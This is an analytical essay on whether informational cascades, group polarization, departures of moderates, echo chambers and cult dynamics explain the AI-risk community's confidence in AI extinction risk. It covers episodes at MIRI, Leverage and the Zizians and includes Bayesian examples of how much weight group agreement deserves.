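Most people can't examine every argument, so they rely on others, which is usually sensible. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can go wrong even when everyone reasons perfectly, using the paper's own submission to journals as an example. A referee who hears that another journal has already rejected the paper should lean a little towards rejecting it too. The next referee hears about two rejections and leans further, although the second may have been largely a response to the first.

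In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people decided, but not why. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and a long queue of others each have to say whether AI is dangerous. The two answers are equally likely to be right at the start, and each person's private evidence points to the right one two times in three.

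Ann gives the answer her reading supports. If Ben's reading supports the same answer, he repeats it. If it supports the opposite answer, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. Now suppose that Ann and Ben have both said "dangerous" and Cara's reading points to "safe". Ann's answer is as strong a piece of evidence as Cara's own reading, and Ben's adds a little more, since he was more likely to agree with Ann if his reading did. Together they outweigh Cara's reading, so she should say "dangerous" too. But she would have said so whatever she had read, so the next person, knowing this, learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position she was. From then on everyone gives the same answer, and their own reading adds nothing to what the group knows. The paper calls this an informational cascade.

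In nine such queues, on average, Ann and Ben both answer correctly in five, both answer wrongly in two, and disagree in two. When they disagree, their answers cancel out and Cara starts afresh as if she were Ann. So of every seven queues that settle, two (about 29%) settle on the wrong answer. That is only slightly better than one person reading alone, who would be wrong 33% of the time. If 101 people had instead revealed what they had read and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. Cascades also start quickly, and by the tenth person the chance that the queue is still undecided is below one in a thousand.

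Respected people make this worse. If Ann is even slightly better informed than everyone else, Ben should copy her even when his own reading disagrees, and so should everyone after him. The whole queue is then exactly as reliable as Ann. The others would do better if she were slightly less well informed than they are, because Ben would then follow his own reading and so reveal it to those after him. One of the sceptics Trötzmüller interviewed had a similar worry about Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

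However, the cascade model is a poor complete explanation of the community's beliefs. It assumes that people see one another's decisions but not the reasons for them, and few groups have published their reasons at greater length than the rationalists. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that when people can also see the evidence, a long enough run of contrary evidence will change the crowd's behaviour. They also found that a small piece of public news can reverse a cascade, because everyone in the queue can work out that the consensus rests on very little. Conformity that comes from punishment or a wish to fit in tends instead to grow more rigid with time. The community's belief has lasted for more than twenty years, through a great deal of public news about AI, so it seems more likely to rest on stated reasons or social ties than on a cascade.

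The model fits better when people don't share their reasons. They mention a p(doom) over dinner without explaining it, or their friends notice that they have taken a job in AI safety. Some also withhold their reasons for expecting powerful AI soon because they fear helping someone build it, as a MIRI employee explained to Jessica Taylor.

There is better evidence that members defer to one another, because some of them say they do. Someone who worked at 80,000 Hours, commenting on Sempere's essay in a personal capacity, described deferring "at a discount" to people who know a lot about AI and have high estimates. The commenter found their arguments fairly persuasive, settled on a lower but still substantial probability, and then lowered it again to about 5% because of worries like Sempere's. The commenter also suspected that such discounts give researchers a reason to state more extreme figures.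 Another reader could see the temptation but had seen no sign of anyone giving in to it. This reader suspected that many people say 5% to mean "can't rule it out", and wondered why hardly anyone says 0.1%.

An estimate made this way is reasonable for the person who makes it, but others go wrong if they count it as a separate opinion. Suppose one analyst finds evidence that is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. A newcomer who starts from even odds should then put the chance that it is dangerous at 75%. Four colleagues read the analysis, trust it, and repeat the conclusion. If the newcomer treats all five as having investigated independently, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 to 1, and the newcomer's estimate rises from 75% to 99.6%, even though the four colleagues added no new evidence.

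The colleagues' agreement is some evidence, since they might have spotted an error, but it is much weaker evidence than four new investigations would be. How much weaker depends on how carefully they checked. Surveys of the community have the same weakness. The 59 published answers from the February summit came from people who read the same essays and talk to one another, so they amount to far fewer than 59 separate judgements. A better survey would ask each person for two figures, one based only on the reasons they have examined and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. The gap between the two would show how much each person deferred to others.

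### Talking to people who agree

Copying can make a group agree on a view, and discussion can make that view more extreme. *The Law of Group Polarization*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), describes how people who lean the same way tend to hold a more extreme version of their original opinion after discussing it. People who oppose the minimum wage, for example, will probably oppose it more strongly after talking to one another.

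Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested this on 63 Colorado citizens, who met in small groups in Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After discussing global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples, the Boulder groups were more liberal on all three subjects than before, and the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative.

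Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) lists Sunstein's three causes of polarization as information, corroboration and social comparison. Information matters because a group that leans one way will mostly know arguments for that side. Suppose six people meet to talk about AI, and each knows two reasons to worry and one reason not to. If the reasons to worry are all different but everyone has the same reason not to, they will each leave with 12 arguments for worrying and one against. It is reasonable for them to be moved by ten good arguments they hadn't heard before, but a mistake to forget that six other people would have brought different ones.

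Corroboration means that people grow more confident when they find that others agree with them, and confident people tend to take stronger positions. Social comparison is the wish to look good to others in the group. If everyone in the group admires concern about AI and wants to seem slightly more concerned than average, the average will rise.

Groups also spend most of their time on what everyone already knows, and neglect facts that only a few members have. According to Quillette, this leads to big blunders in governments and think tanks, among other places. As a small example, Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen mostly kept her doubts from her friends in EA Finland.

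Nobody seems to have repeated the Colorado experiment with members of the AI-risk community, so the evidence that they polarise one another is mostly testimony, such as MacAskill's and the Columbia organiser's accounts of social pressure. But the MIRI staff member who answered Sempere described pressure that pushes in several directions. Some groups of friends in EA, this person wrote, will think you are dumb if you worry about AI at all, and others will think so if your p(doom) is below 90%. Sunstein's theory would predict something like that, with each circle moving away from the others, and it would help to explain why MIRI's staff gave much higher figures than everyone else in Bensinger's 2021 survey. (MIRI may also have hired people who already had high estimates, which would produce the same figures.)

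A test would be easy to run. The organisers of a retreat could ask guests privately for their estimates before anyone had spoken, and again at the end. They could put half of the guests into discussion groups with similar estimates and half into mixed groups. If estimates became more extreme only in the similar groups, the cause would be who was in the group rather than the arguments.

### When the moderates go

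A group can become more extreme even if none of its members changes their mind. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, made this point to his own readers long before outsiders took much interest in them. He borrowed the idea from physics. Physicists make a cloud of trapped atoms extremely cold by letting the fastest ones escape. Each escaping atom takes more than the average energy with it, so the remaining cloud is colder.

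Yudkowsky thought that something similar happens when a group suffers a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about its founder. The members with the most doubts leave first, and they had been moderating the others' views. Suppose ten people put p(doom) at 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90%. Their average is 35.5%. If the three least worried people leave, the average rises to about 46%, though none of the remaining seven has changed their estimate. The person at 20%, once near the middle of the group, is now its most sceptical member.

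His examples included the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand. When they learned of her affair with Nathaniel Branden, many left with him, and the institute that carries on her work reportedly became more fanatical than the original circle. He had also belonged to a transhumanist mailing list where a few social democrats insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians left or stopped posting, and the list moved to the left.

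*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* also advises groups to be prejudiced in favour of tolerating dissent, and to wait until well after it seems justified before throwing anybody out, because once the oddest member has gone, somebody else becomes the oddest. In a footnote on running internet forums, Yudkowsky advised particular caution about ejecting "articulate trolls", since they make milder disagreement look normal. He added that there shouldn't be so many that they start to dominate conversations, and warned that the theory may not have served him well in practice.

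Either side in the dispute over Yarrow Bouchard could have quoted that footnote. There was reason to keep her, because a prolific critic makes it easier for a milder one to speak up, but also to restrain her, because she wrote so much that she risked dominating the conversation.

Later research contradicts a historical example that Yudkowsky used. He began from the observation that cults often come back stronger after a prophecy fails, and took the example from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by three psychologists. It describes a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would come in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither arrived, the believers became more convinced and started looking for converts. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to show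 that this account is false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date, and afterwards Martin recanted and the group dissolved. One of the psychologists had posed as a spiritual authority within the group, and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the study.

When researchers followed other groups through failed prophecies, they generally found that enthusiasm fell. Kelly argues that scholars came to believe otherwise partly because surviving cults are easier to study than vanished ones. One influential review listed five groups as survivors, but two of them had fallen apart immediately. A group's average confidence still rises when its moderates leave, but a shock may break a group up more often than it makes the group surer.

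Members of the community have applied the idea to themselves many times. One post that links to Yudkowsky's, from December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, is titled "EA is probably undergoing 'Evaporative Cooling' right now". In June 2023 *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* combined the idea with competition for status. Its tentative explanation is that when people in a small group feel insecure, or compete for limited resources, they try to show more devotion than one another. Those who find the standard too demanding leave, the standard rises for the rest, and members profess increasingly extreme beliefs to prove their commitment.

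Some doubters have left, Torres for good and Bouchard for several months. This explanation is therefore plausible, but nobody knows whether their departure raised the average estimate. The community has also grown quickly, and the newcomers could easily include more moderates than the community has lost. To find out, somebody would have to follow the same few hundred people for several years, including those who drop out, and measure how much of any change came from people changing their minds and how much from people joining or leaving.

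### Not hearing critics, or not trusting them

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that showing people a good objection can correct overconfidence in some groups but not in others. In an *epistemic bubble*, people don't hear opposing views, often because their friends and reading happen to leave them out. In an *echo chamber*, people may hear opposing views often, but they have learned to distrust whoever holds them. New information can burst a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber, because members have been told that outsiders will attack them and they take each attack as confirmation.

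Sunstein (2009) had noticed the same danger in groups that cut themselves off. Once members discredit what outsiders know and think, their views keep growing more extreme for as long as they talk to each other.

The AI-risk community as a whole isn't much of a bubble. Users of its forums gave high scores to long critiques by Karnofsky and Grace, and regular readers will come across sceptics. Some parts of the community may still be bubbles. Valentine spent fourteen years among the rationalists and was surprised to learn that most forecasts gave longer timelines than the ones everybody talked about.

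It is harder to say whether the community is an echo chamber, because distrust can be well founded. Raemon came to trust certain critics less after reading them and finding that they had missed the point. People ordinarily decide whom to believe this way, and it is different from dismissing critics unread. The warning sign would be newcomers learning that sceptics are ignorant, or paid by AI companies, before hearing any of the sceptics' arguments. Nick Laing's suspicion of Barnett and his co-founders came close to this, but it concerned a real conflict of interest, and other people on the same page debated the essay's arguments.

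In another LessWrong discussion, a researcher wanted readers to take seriously the possibility that alignment is unachievable. A commenter replied that the argument was more than 90% likely to be crankery. The researcher understood the reaction, given how many projects compete for attention, but warned that insiders can create an echo chamber when they judge outsiders' work quickly and confidently, and asked what would follow if the argument was right despite those odds. This outsider was more pessimistic than the community, so members don't distrust only optimists. A busy expert can't read everything, and someone who dismisses twenty bad arguments after a glance will be right most of the time, but will also give only a glance to a good argument from a stranger.

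### Sceptics are a group too

Defenders of the community can fairly answer that all of this applies to their opponents too. In the example of the thousand people, the 300 who left at premise 1 could form their own group. They would be as unanimous as the 168 believers, after hearing only a fifth of the case. Sceptics also copy respected sceptics, talk mainly to one another, and lose the friends who start to worry.

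The MIRI staff member went further and argued that the more important bias is toward dismissing the risk. Machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on extinction risk, and outsiders naturally treat the machine-learning researchers as the experts, but those researchers have financial and social reasons to say that their field isn't dangerous. The staff member added that academics in general have a strong incentive to ignore the subject, because they would find it hard to publish on it in leading journals. This argument was made in early 2023 and is now somewhat out of date, since many of the AI researchers in Grace's later surveys put the risk at 10% or more.

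The staff member also described social pressure in EA. By 2023 its leaders and largest funders were very worried about AI, which gave people a reason to sound worried too. The most comfortable position was to call the risk big enough to take seriously but smaller than MIRI thought. Someone at MIRI has an obvious interest in believing that colleagues with milder views are conforming. But the suggestion deserves attention because critics usually assume that social pressure in the community always favours the highest estimates of risk, and this insider describes pressure towards the middle.

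Two groups can both be overconfident, so their biases don't necessarily cancel out. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that doesn't make anyone else's estimate of extinction more accurate. If agreement within a group is weak evidence, it is weak for both sides, and anyone who is nearly certain that AI will or won't cause extinction needs reasons that would persuade someone who didn't know how many others shared them.

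### Calibration, forecasts and bets

The community also has habits meant to prevent overconfidence. In a law-review article on group decisions, Sunstein recommended that groups use markets in which people bet on future events, and observed that public and private institutions rarely do. Rationalists enthusiastically adopted these markets, along with public forecasting and calibration training. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. People practise by answering many questions with known answers, giving each of their answers a probability, and checking their score.

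These methods counter double counting and polarisation. Somebody who multiplies one analyst's evidence into odds of 243 to 1 will say "99.6%" too often, and will lose points or money when events they called unlikely keep happening. Publishing a number also makes it harder for a forecaster to drift with the group's opinion, because readers can compare the old number with the new one.

They do less to correct for the absence of people who left or of arguments that nobody wrote. A market can include sceptics' opinions only if sceptics take part, and someone who finds the subject silly has little reason to. Prizes for opposing arguments, like Open Philanthropy's, address that problem more directly.

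Training also helps only the people who accept the result. Sempere mentioned someone he had met at an EA social event who was badly calibrated on Open Philanthropy's practice tool but gave a 96% chance of doom by 2070. One person's case doesn't show how common this is, but a poor score on ordinary questions is a good reason to be less sure about a harder one.

Even a perfect score on other questions would not show that someone's confidence about human extinction is well calibrated. If someone answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, they learn that they are overconfident about that sort of question. They can't practise this way on extinction, because it could happen only once and nobody would be left to collect a bet. The AI Futures Project could discover in November 2026 that its model of AI progress was wrong because a measurement had contradicted it. No measurement has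 yet tested claims about what a superintelligence would want as clearly. Forecasts and bets can therefore correct the community on premise 1 and on timelines, but they can do little to correct it on the later premises until somebody derives a prediction about the AIs that already exist.

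## Is it fair to call the community a cult or a religion?

Some critics explain the community's confidence by calling it a cult or a religion. Neither word has a settled meaning. Reason's *Cult Country* (2021) says that people have never agreed on what a cult is, and that the main practical difference between a cult and a religion is whether the group has been around long enough for you to feel comfortable with it. The host of the Clearer Thinking podcast guessed in a 2021 episode that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start calling a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. Rationalists have at least one of these traits, a set of strong beliefs that most people around them don't share.

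*What makes something a cult?*, by Travis M., reports that when people rated groups, they paid most attention to control, isolation and the suppression of outside information, and less to strange practices or unusual predictions. These ratings reflect how people use the word "cult", not which groups do harm, but researchers have emphasised similar things. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed people who had been through "thought reform" in Communist China, listed eight features of such programmes in 1961. They included control over what people can hear and say, and a "sacred science", meaning a doctrine that nobody may question.

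Four criteria cover most of this ground:

- a leader whose authority nobody can question
- isolation from outsiders
- a ban on doubt
- a heavy cost of leaving

None of them depends on whether the group's beliefs are true, or on whether it expects the world to end.

### The community as a whole

Yudkowsky is the closest thing the community has to a leader. Brennan (2025), in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, writes that Yudkowsky has kept his distance from community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and discourages social isolation. Brennan is a rationalist and so not a neutral judge, but the surveys support the view that Yudkowsky's authority is limited. He puts p(doom) above 95%, while the median guest at the February 2026 summit put the risk at 25%. If his authority were unquestioned, the guests' estimates would be closer to his.

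The community as a whole isn't isolated either. Its members argue on public websites, and many live far from California. Some Bay Area researchers live, work and date within the same circle, but nobody requires them to. Forum users have given high scores to attacks on the extinction premises, and funders have paid prizes for them. The pressures that newcomers and mediocre sceptics describe are real, but they are much weaker than a ban on doubt.

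The consequences of leaving vary most from person to person. Torres received threats. Valentine co-founded CFAR in 2012, left in 2018, and decided in 2020 that he had been using the fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". He said so on LessWrong, and in October 2024 his essay on another subject still scored 378 there. Someone whose job, home and friends all depend on the community would have much more to lose than a writer with an established reputation.

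### Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians

Some small groups inside or near the community meet the criteria. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups, as well as others who knew the community's early years. Some were Brennan's former partners or clients. Those ties made them unusually frank, but also make the essay an insider's account.

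Leverage Research set out to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, and the organisation took care of their meals, transport and post. They examined one another's minds in sessions that could last six hours or more. Some came to believe that harmful mental habits could pass from person to person, and called these "demons", at first as a metaphor. Eventually factions fought each other with occult rituals. Teams kept their research secret from one another, so the saner teams couldn't act as a check on the rest.

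Brennan's interviewees insisted that Leverage had no single wrongdoer, and that in the worst teams everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator. So a group whose members depend on it for everything can become abusive without a tyrannical leader.

Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, did have a dominant leader. When a follower objected to his conduct, he would ask several others to speak to that follower. If three told him he was in the wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth. This method works even when group members are fairly independent. If four friends decide separately, and each has a one-in-four chance of siding with the leader, there is a 68% chance that at least one will. The dissenter then hears from a friend who sides with the leader and never learns that others disagreed with him.

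The Zizians, a loose group around a blogger called Ziz, have been linked to six violent deaths. Brennan found no former members to interview and calls this part of the essay speculative. The Zizians cut themselves off from old friends, but Brennan doesn't think isolation is the main explanation. For years they had argued for an obscure version of decision theory under which they should always escalate when threatened, and then they acted on it. A man accused of one of the killings seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog.

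Many academics treat an abusive group's beliefs as excuses for the leader's control. Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the beliefs were the main cause in their own groups. Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously", which means noticing what a belief implies and acting on it. Doing this is dangerous when the belief is wrong, and more so when it came from someone else. Jessica Taylor, who knew people in two of these groups, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

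Fear of AI contributed too. If everyone may soon die, being a nurse or a novelist can seem pointless, but few people have the skills to become safety researchers. Brennan thinks people without those skills may attach themselves to any project that promises to help, or spend years trying to fix whatever stops them from being useful. Some of them end up in a group like Leverage.

Groups did better when they got outside feedback on whether they were succeeding. Leverage's more functional teams included one that was launching a cryptocurrency. A depressed and unemployed newcomer to Benton House, an early rationalist group house, believed in the cause as sincerely as anyone at Leverage did. He learned to program, believing that the future of the universe depended on it, and now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health.

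One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. We can't tell without knowing how many rationalist groups there have been. Six dysfunctional groups out of 60 would be alarming, but six out of 600 might be normal for young people sharing houses in an expensive city. Even a high rate would be weak evidence about how the wider community treats the extinction premises, since belief in demons doesn't follow from them.

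### Jessica Taylor's memoir of MIRI

Taylor (2021), a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, disputes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that all the trouble was in splinter groups. She thought that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

Her account is first-hand. In 2017, as MIRI's leaders came to expect powerful AI sooner, they told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about timelines among rationalists might bring AI closer. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted short timelines, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging whose reasoning to trust. She adds that Yudkowsky would reject this argument. That October she had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelic drugs,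 and came to believe that she had destroyed parts of the world. She asks whether that belief was surprising after a year of hearing that a blog post could do such damage.

This comes closer to forbidding doubt than anything in the forum records. The secrecy had an honest purpose, but it also kept staff from checking the belief that justified it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that Taylor had left out an important fact, which was that she belonged to a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI. According to Alexander, Vassar taught people that society and MIRI were corrupt and encouraged them to take drugs. Alexander thought that most of the psychoses Taylor described came from that circle or from Ziz's, but admitted that he had no hard evidence for all of this. After speaking to Vassar, who disagreed, he added that Vassar might not have been central to the group in which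 the psychoses occurred. He still suspected that Vassar's ideas had unintentionally contributed to them, which Vassar denied.

Taylor answered in December 2021 with *Occupational Infohazards*. She had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar. Two other people who had been psychotic and had spent time with him said he wasn't the main cause. At least two former MIRI employees had become psychotic without talking much to Vassar or Ziz. Her job had included thinking seriously about AIs that torture enormous numbers of people, and she saw her delusion of having created hell as a natural extension of that work.

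The memoir's score was above 200 before Alexander commented. By the time Taylor wrote her follow-up, it had fallen to 61, and his comment had 382. Readers may have been right to think that the missing context mattered. But a respected man's second-hand theory about what had happened in Taylor's mind had easily outscored her own account, and some people went on to repeat it. *Some thoughts on the cults LW had* counts Vassar's circle among the cults but relies on Alexander's comment for that part, so the two aren't independent reports.

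People who had worked with Taylor disputed some of her comparisons with Leverage, but one former colleague at MIRI wrote that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. Taylor herself objects to the word "cult" because it suggests that ordinary companies don't do this kind of harm. She did some of her best research at MIRI and doesn't regret choosing it over Google.

### Is fear of AI an addiction?

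Valentine's explanation is about individuals. In "Here's the exit", posted on LessWrong in 2022, he argued that many readers were using the end of the world to distract themselves from an older pain. Like alcohol, the distraction doesn't remove the pain, so they keep needing more distraction. He thought people could recognise the condition because their bodies prepare for an emergency even though their survival doesn't depend on the next few minutes. He described LessWrong as a game that keeps its players in this state, and told them to get sober by facing the underlying pain. His later proposal about chilling out in 2028 came from the same idea.

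Some readers recognised themselves. One said that this would once have been tremendously good advice, but still thought AI might kill everyone. Another had watched friends proclaim the end of the world whenever a new model came out, each trying to sound more worried than the last. A third felt no such fear, "not even a little", but still expected AI to wipe out humanity. People can evidently hold the belief without the fear, and the first reader kept believing after the fear had gone.

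Readers mainly objected to how Valentine argued. Several thought he was pressing his own frame on them, since he could treat any disagreement as a symptom of the addiction. One pointed out that you could say the same to a baseball fan. Valentine answered that he didn't care whether people accepted his frame, and that he had written for those who felt trapped, not to set out a rigorous model. That is a fair defence of advice. But as an explanation of why other people believe in AI doom, his argument has the same fault that critics find in the community, because nothing a believer says could count against it.

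Another reader objected that the post sounded all-or-nothing, when almost all the good work in history has probably come from people who were still sorting out their emotions. Valentine later commented that he did see basically no point in someone working on AI risk until they had dissolved this particular pattern, or could at least notice it and stop it from controlling what they do. That goes too far, because a frightened engineer can find a real crack in a bridge, and colleagues can check it without considering the engineer's emotions. Fear does more damage where nobody can check the result, as with most claims about a superintelligence's goals.

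### The Secular Solstice

Every December, rationalists in several cities hold a Secular Solstice, which is something like a church service. Raymond Arnold started the tradition in New York in 2011. People sing together and listen to short speeches as the room gets darker. At the darkest point, someone usually talks about death or the possibility that humanity won't survive. Then the lights come back and the songs become more hopeful.

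The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in 1912 that rituals bind participants together, whatever the ritual is supposed to be about. Someone can sing at a Solstice while thinking that AI is harmless, just as plenty of atheists enjoy singing carols. Attendance is therefore poor evidence that a person accepts the extinction premises. The ritual could still make those premises harder to give up, if someone who stopped believing in the danger felt like an outsider at one of the friendliest gatherings of the year. One simple test is whether the organisers would let a known sceptic give the speech in the dark.

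Besides its rituals, the community resembles a religion in its talk of an approaching end and a possible paradise. At 17, Zack Davis, a long-time rationalist, wrote in his diary that dreams of a technological utopia were a lot like religious stories of salvation, except more plausible. In August 2025 he tried to talk the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz, who was writing a book about the rationalists, out of relying on the comparison. He argued that it fits the futurist Ray Kurzweil much better than Yudkowsky, yet Kurzweil's visions of immortality never caught on in the same way. Davis thought Yudkowsky succeeded because people fluent in science found his philosophy credible and put AI in the same category as asteroid strikes and global warming. He also thought it was a mistake to judge any belief by the kind of story it resembles.

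Metz replied that Davis had explained his position well, but that other people's positions deserved a place too. Davis is right that a resemblance can't refute anything, but it is still a reason for some extra care, because people have often been attracted to stories about the end of the world when the evidence for them was poor.

### When prophecy fails

People who compare the community to a doomsday cult often expect it to become more fervent when its predictions fail. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger and two colleagues about Dorothy Martin's flying-saucer group. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people try to reduce the discomfort they feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. On this theory, a believer who has given up a job for a prophecy may find it easier to explain away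 its failure than to admit the mistake.

The archives that Kelly used show how far the researchers caused the events they reported. Martin's followers revered one researcher, Henry Riecken, as "Brother Henry". When no saucer came, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain its absence and walked out, then returned, apparently ecstatic, and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the "Christmas message" only after that. It said that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and the book treats it as a prime example of faith surviving failure. Another observer faked messages from space. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* (2025), the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

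Festinger's own accounts are also inconsistent. The 1956 book classes only eight of the 33 people who came to the Michigan meetings as heavily committed, but a year later he wrote that the whole group of 25 to 30 had believed completely. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which describes the prediction.

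Not everyone thinks this refutes the theory. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and her closest followers became more committed to flying saucers in general. Kelly argues that this doesn't count, because the prophecy was about a flood on a particular date. A group can drop a failed prediction and keep the outlook that produced it. Someone in the AI-doom community, for example, could drop a forecast for 2027 and still accept all five premises.

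The psychologist Harmon-Jones also defends dissonance theory, which is supported by much more than one study of a cult. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* adds that the theory never predicted that belief would always grow stronger after a failure, and that Festinger set five conditions for this to happen. The believer must be deeply convinced, must have done something for the belief that is hard to undo, and must have the support of other believers. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it, and they must then do so in a way the believer can't deny.

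Some members of the AI-risk community meet the three conditions about believers. But the extinction premises have no date and haven't been clearly refuted, so Festinger's theory doesn't apply to them, even if it is correct. It could apply to dated forecasts. When AI progress in 2025 fell short of the scenario in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland published the shortfall and expected automation to take longer, the opposite of what you would expect from the doomsday comparison.

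### What the label does to an argument

In the exchange under Taylor's memoir, Alexander wrote that he hated admitting that cults are possible. We normally assume that adults can think for themselves and leave a group that is bad for them, and calling a group a cult implies that its members no longer can. Anyone can make that claim about people they disagree with. He imagined evangelical Christians deciding that a friend who had become an atheist was in a cult and needed deprogramming. Taylor replied that he was contradicting himself. If a few conversations can't break someone's mind, he had no case against Vassar, and if they can, Leverage's fear of harmful mental influence wasn't so silly. Alexander admitted that he was being somewhat inconsistent.

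His worry applies to critics who call the whole AI-risk community a cult. They can use the word to ignore a member's reasons, and the community as a whole doesn't meet the four criteria that would justify it. The word is fair for the Zizians, and nearly fair for Black Lotus and the worst teams at Leverage. By Taylor's account, MIRI in 2017 had some of the same features, but applying the word to everyone who worries about AI is only an insult. Calling the worry a religion is also only an insult if the critic just means that it involves the end of the world.

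The criteria are more useful to someone deciding whether to join a particular house or employer. Brennan suggests keeping work, housing and therapy separate, having several friends who aren't rationalists, and doing things that can visibly succeed or fail. Brennan also advises trusting a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, particularly if it concludes that something is so important that nothing else matters. The standard case for AI doom has five steps, and some members conclude from it that nothing else matters, so the advice applies to the community's central argument as well as to its splinter groups.

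## If the criticism is right, is the danger any smaller?

Even if every complaint about the AI-risk community is correct, from the retreats to the rate limits, AI might still kill everyone. The danger depends on what the AI systems turn out to be like, and cliquishness among the people who warned about them doesn't make those systems any safer.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. He was right that benzene is a ring, even though dreams are a very unreliable source of chemistry.

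Some of the attacks on Jacob Coxon in September 2026 had this fault, since AI would be no less dangerous even if they had all been true. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) tells readers not to worry about Coxon's scenario. But he also defends Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee, lied about how long he had worked at Anthropic, or described him as a Democratic operative without real evidence.

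The source of a claim does matter when we have to take somebody's word for it. Only people inside the laboratories know what their colleagues say in private, so Coxon's honesty and job history are relevant to his report that his colleagues are frightened, but much less relevant to whether those colleagues are right. Marcus similarly thinks Coxon's three years at OpenAI and Anthropic qualify him to describe how people there think, but that some of his other claims are outside his expertise.

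### What is a group's agreement worth?

Critics also have a stronger argument, which philosophers call a debunking argument. They can argue that people would have held a belief whether or not it was true, so the fact that they hold it is weak evidence for it. The belief may still be true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may also be right today, but nobody can learn the temperature by reading it.

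Suppose someone gives a 5% chance that AI threatens human extinction, before considering what the AI-risk community thinks. They then learn that the community's members broadly agree that the threat is serious. Such agreement was 95% likely if the threat is real, but might still have been 80% likely if it isn't, because selection, unequal effort, copying, polarisation and the departure of moderates could have produced it.

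In a hypothetical set of 10,000 equally likely worlds, AI is dangerous in 500, and the community agrees in 475 of those. It also agrees in 7,600 of the 9,500 worlds where AI is safe. AI is therefore dangerous in 475 of the 8,075 worlds with agreement, or just under 6%, so learning that the community agrees barely raises the person's estimate from 5%.

If the community's members thought more independently, they might have only a 20% chance of agreeing on a threat that didn't exist. Then 1,900 of the safe worlds would contain agreement, and AI would be dangerous in 475 of the 2,375 worlds with agreement, or 20%. The table also includes a case in which agreement is equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous, and a second person who starts from 0.1%, as some superforecasters do.

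| Chance of agreement if AI is safe | Estimate, starting from 5% | Estimate, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 5.9% | 0.12% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.1% |

So the criticism should matter a lot to some believers. A person who went from 5% to 20% because so many clever people agreed, and who now decides that those people would probably have agreed even if AI were not dangerous, should go back to about 6%. They should go below 5% only if agreement is *less* likely in a world where AI is dangerous, and critics don't argue that. The criticism should matter little to a person who started at 0.1%, since they reach only about 0.5% even in the most generous row of the table.

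Nobody has measured whether the right figure is nearer 20% or 80%. The figure matters less to people who have studied the arguments, because they have a reason for their belief besides other people's agreement. Their belief could still be debunked, since a weak argument can feel strong among friends. Someone who first heard the case from new friends at a five-day retreat would do well to go through the five premises again at home, along with a good critic's objections.

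Answering this question means judging the argument while setting aside who made it. Lawfare, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, judged its central claim unproven because it depends on questions that are still open, and that verdict doesn't depend on the two men's social ties.

### Hinton, Bengio and the mathematicians

If agreement inside the community is weak evidence because members influence one another, agreement from outside should be stronger evidence. Suppose a careful outsider who examines the case is twice as likely to come away worried if the danger is real as if it isn't. When the person at 6% learns of one outsider who came away worried, their estimate rises to about 11%. That outsider is stronger evidence than the whole community was in the 80% example. Three would raise the estimate to 33%, provided they reached their conclusions independently.

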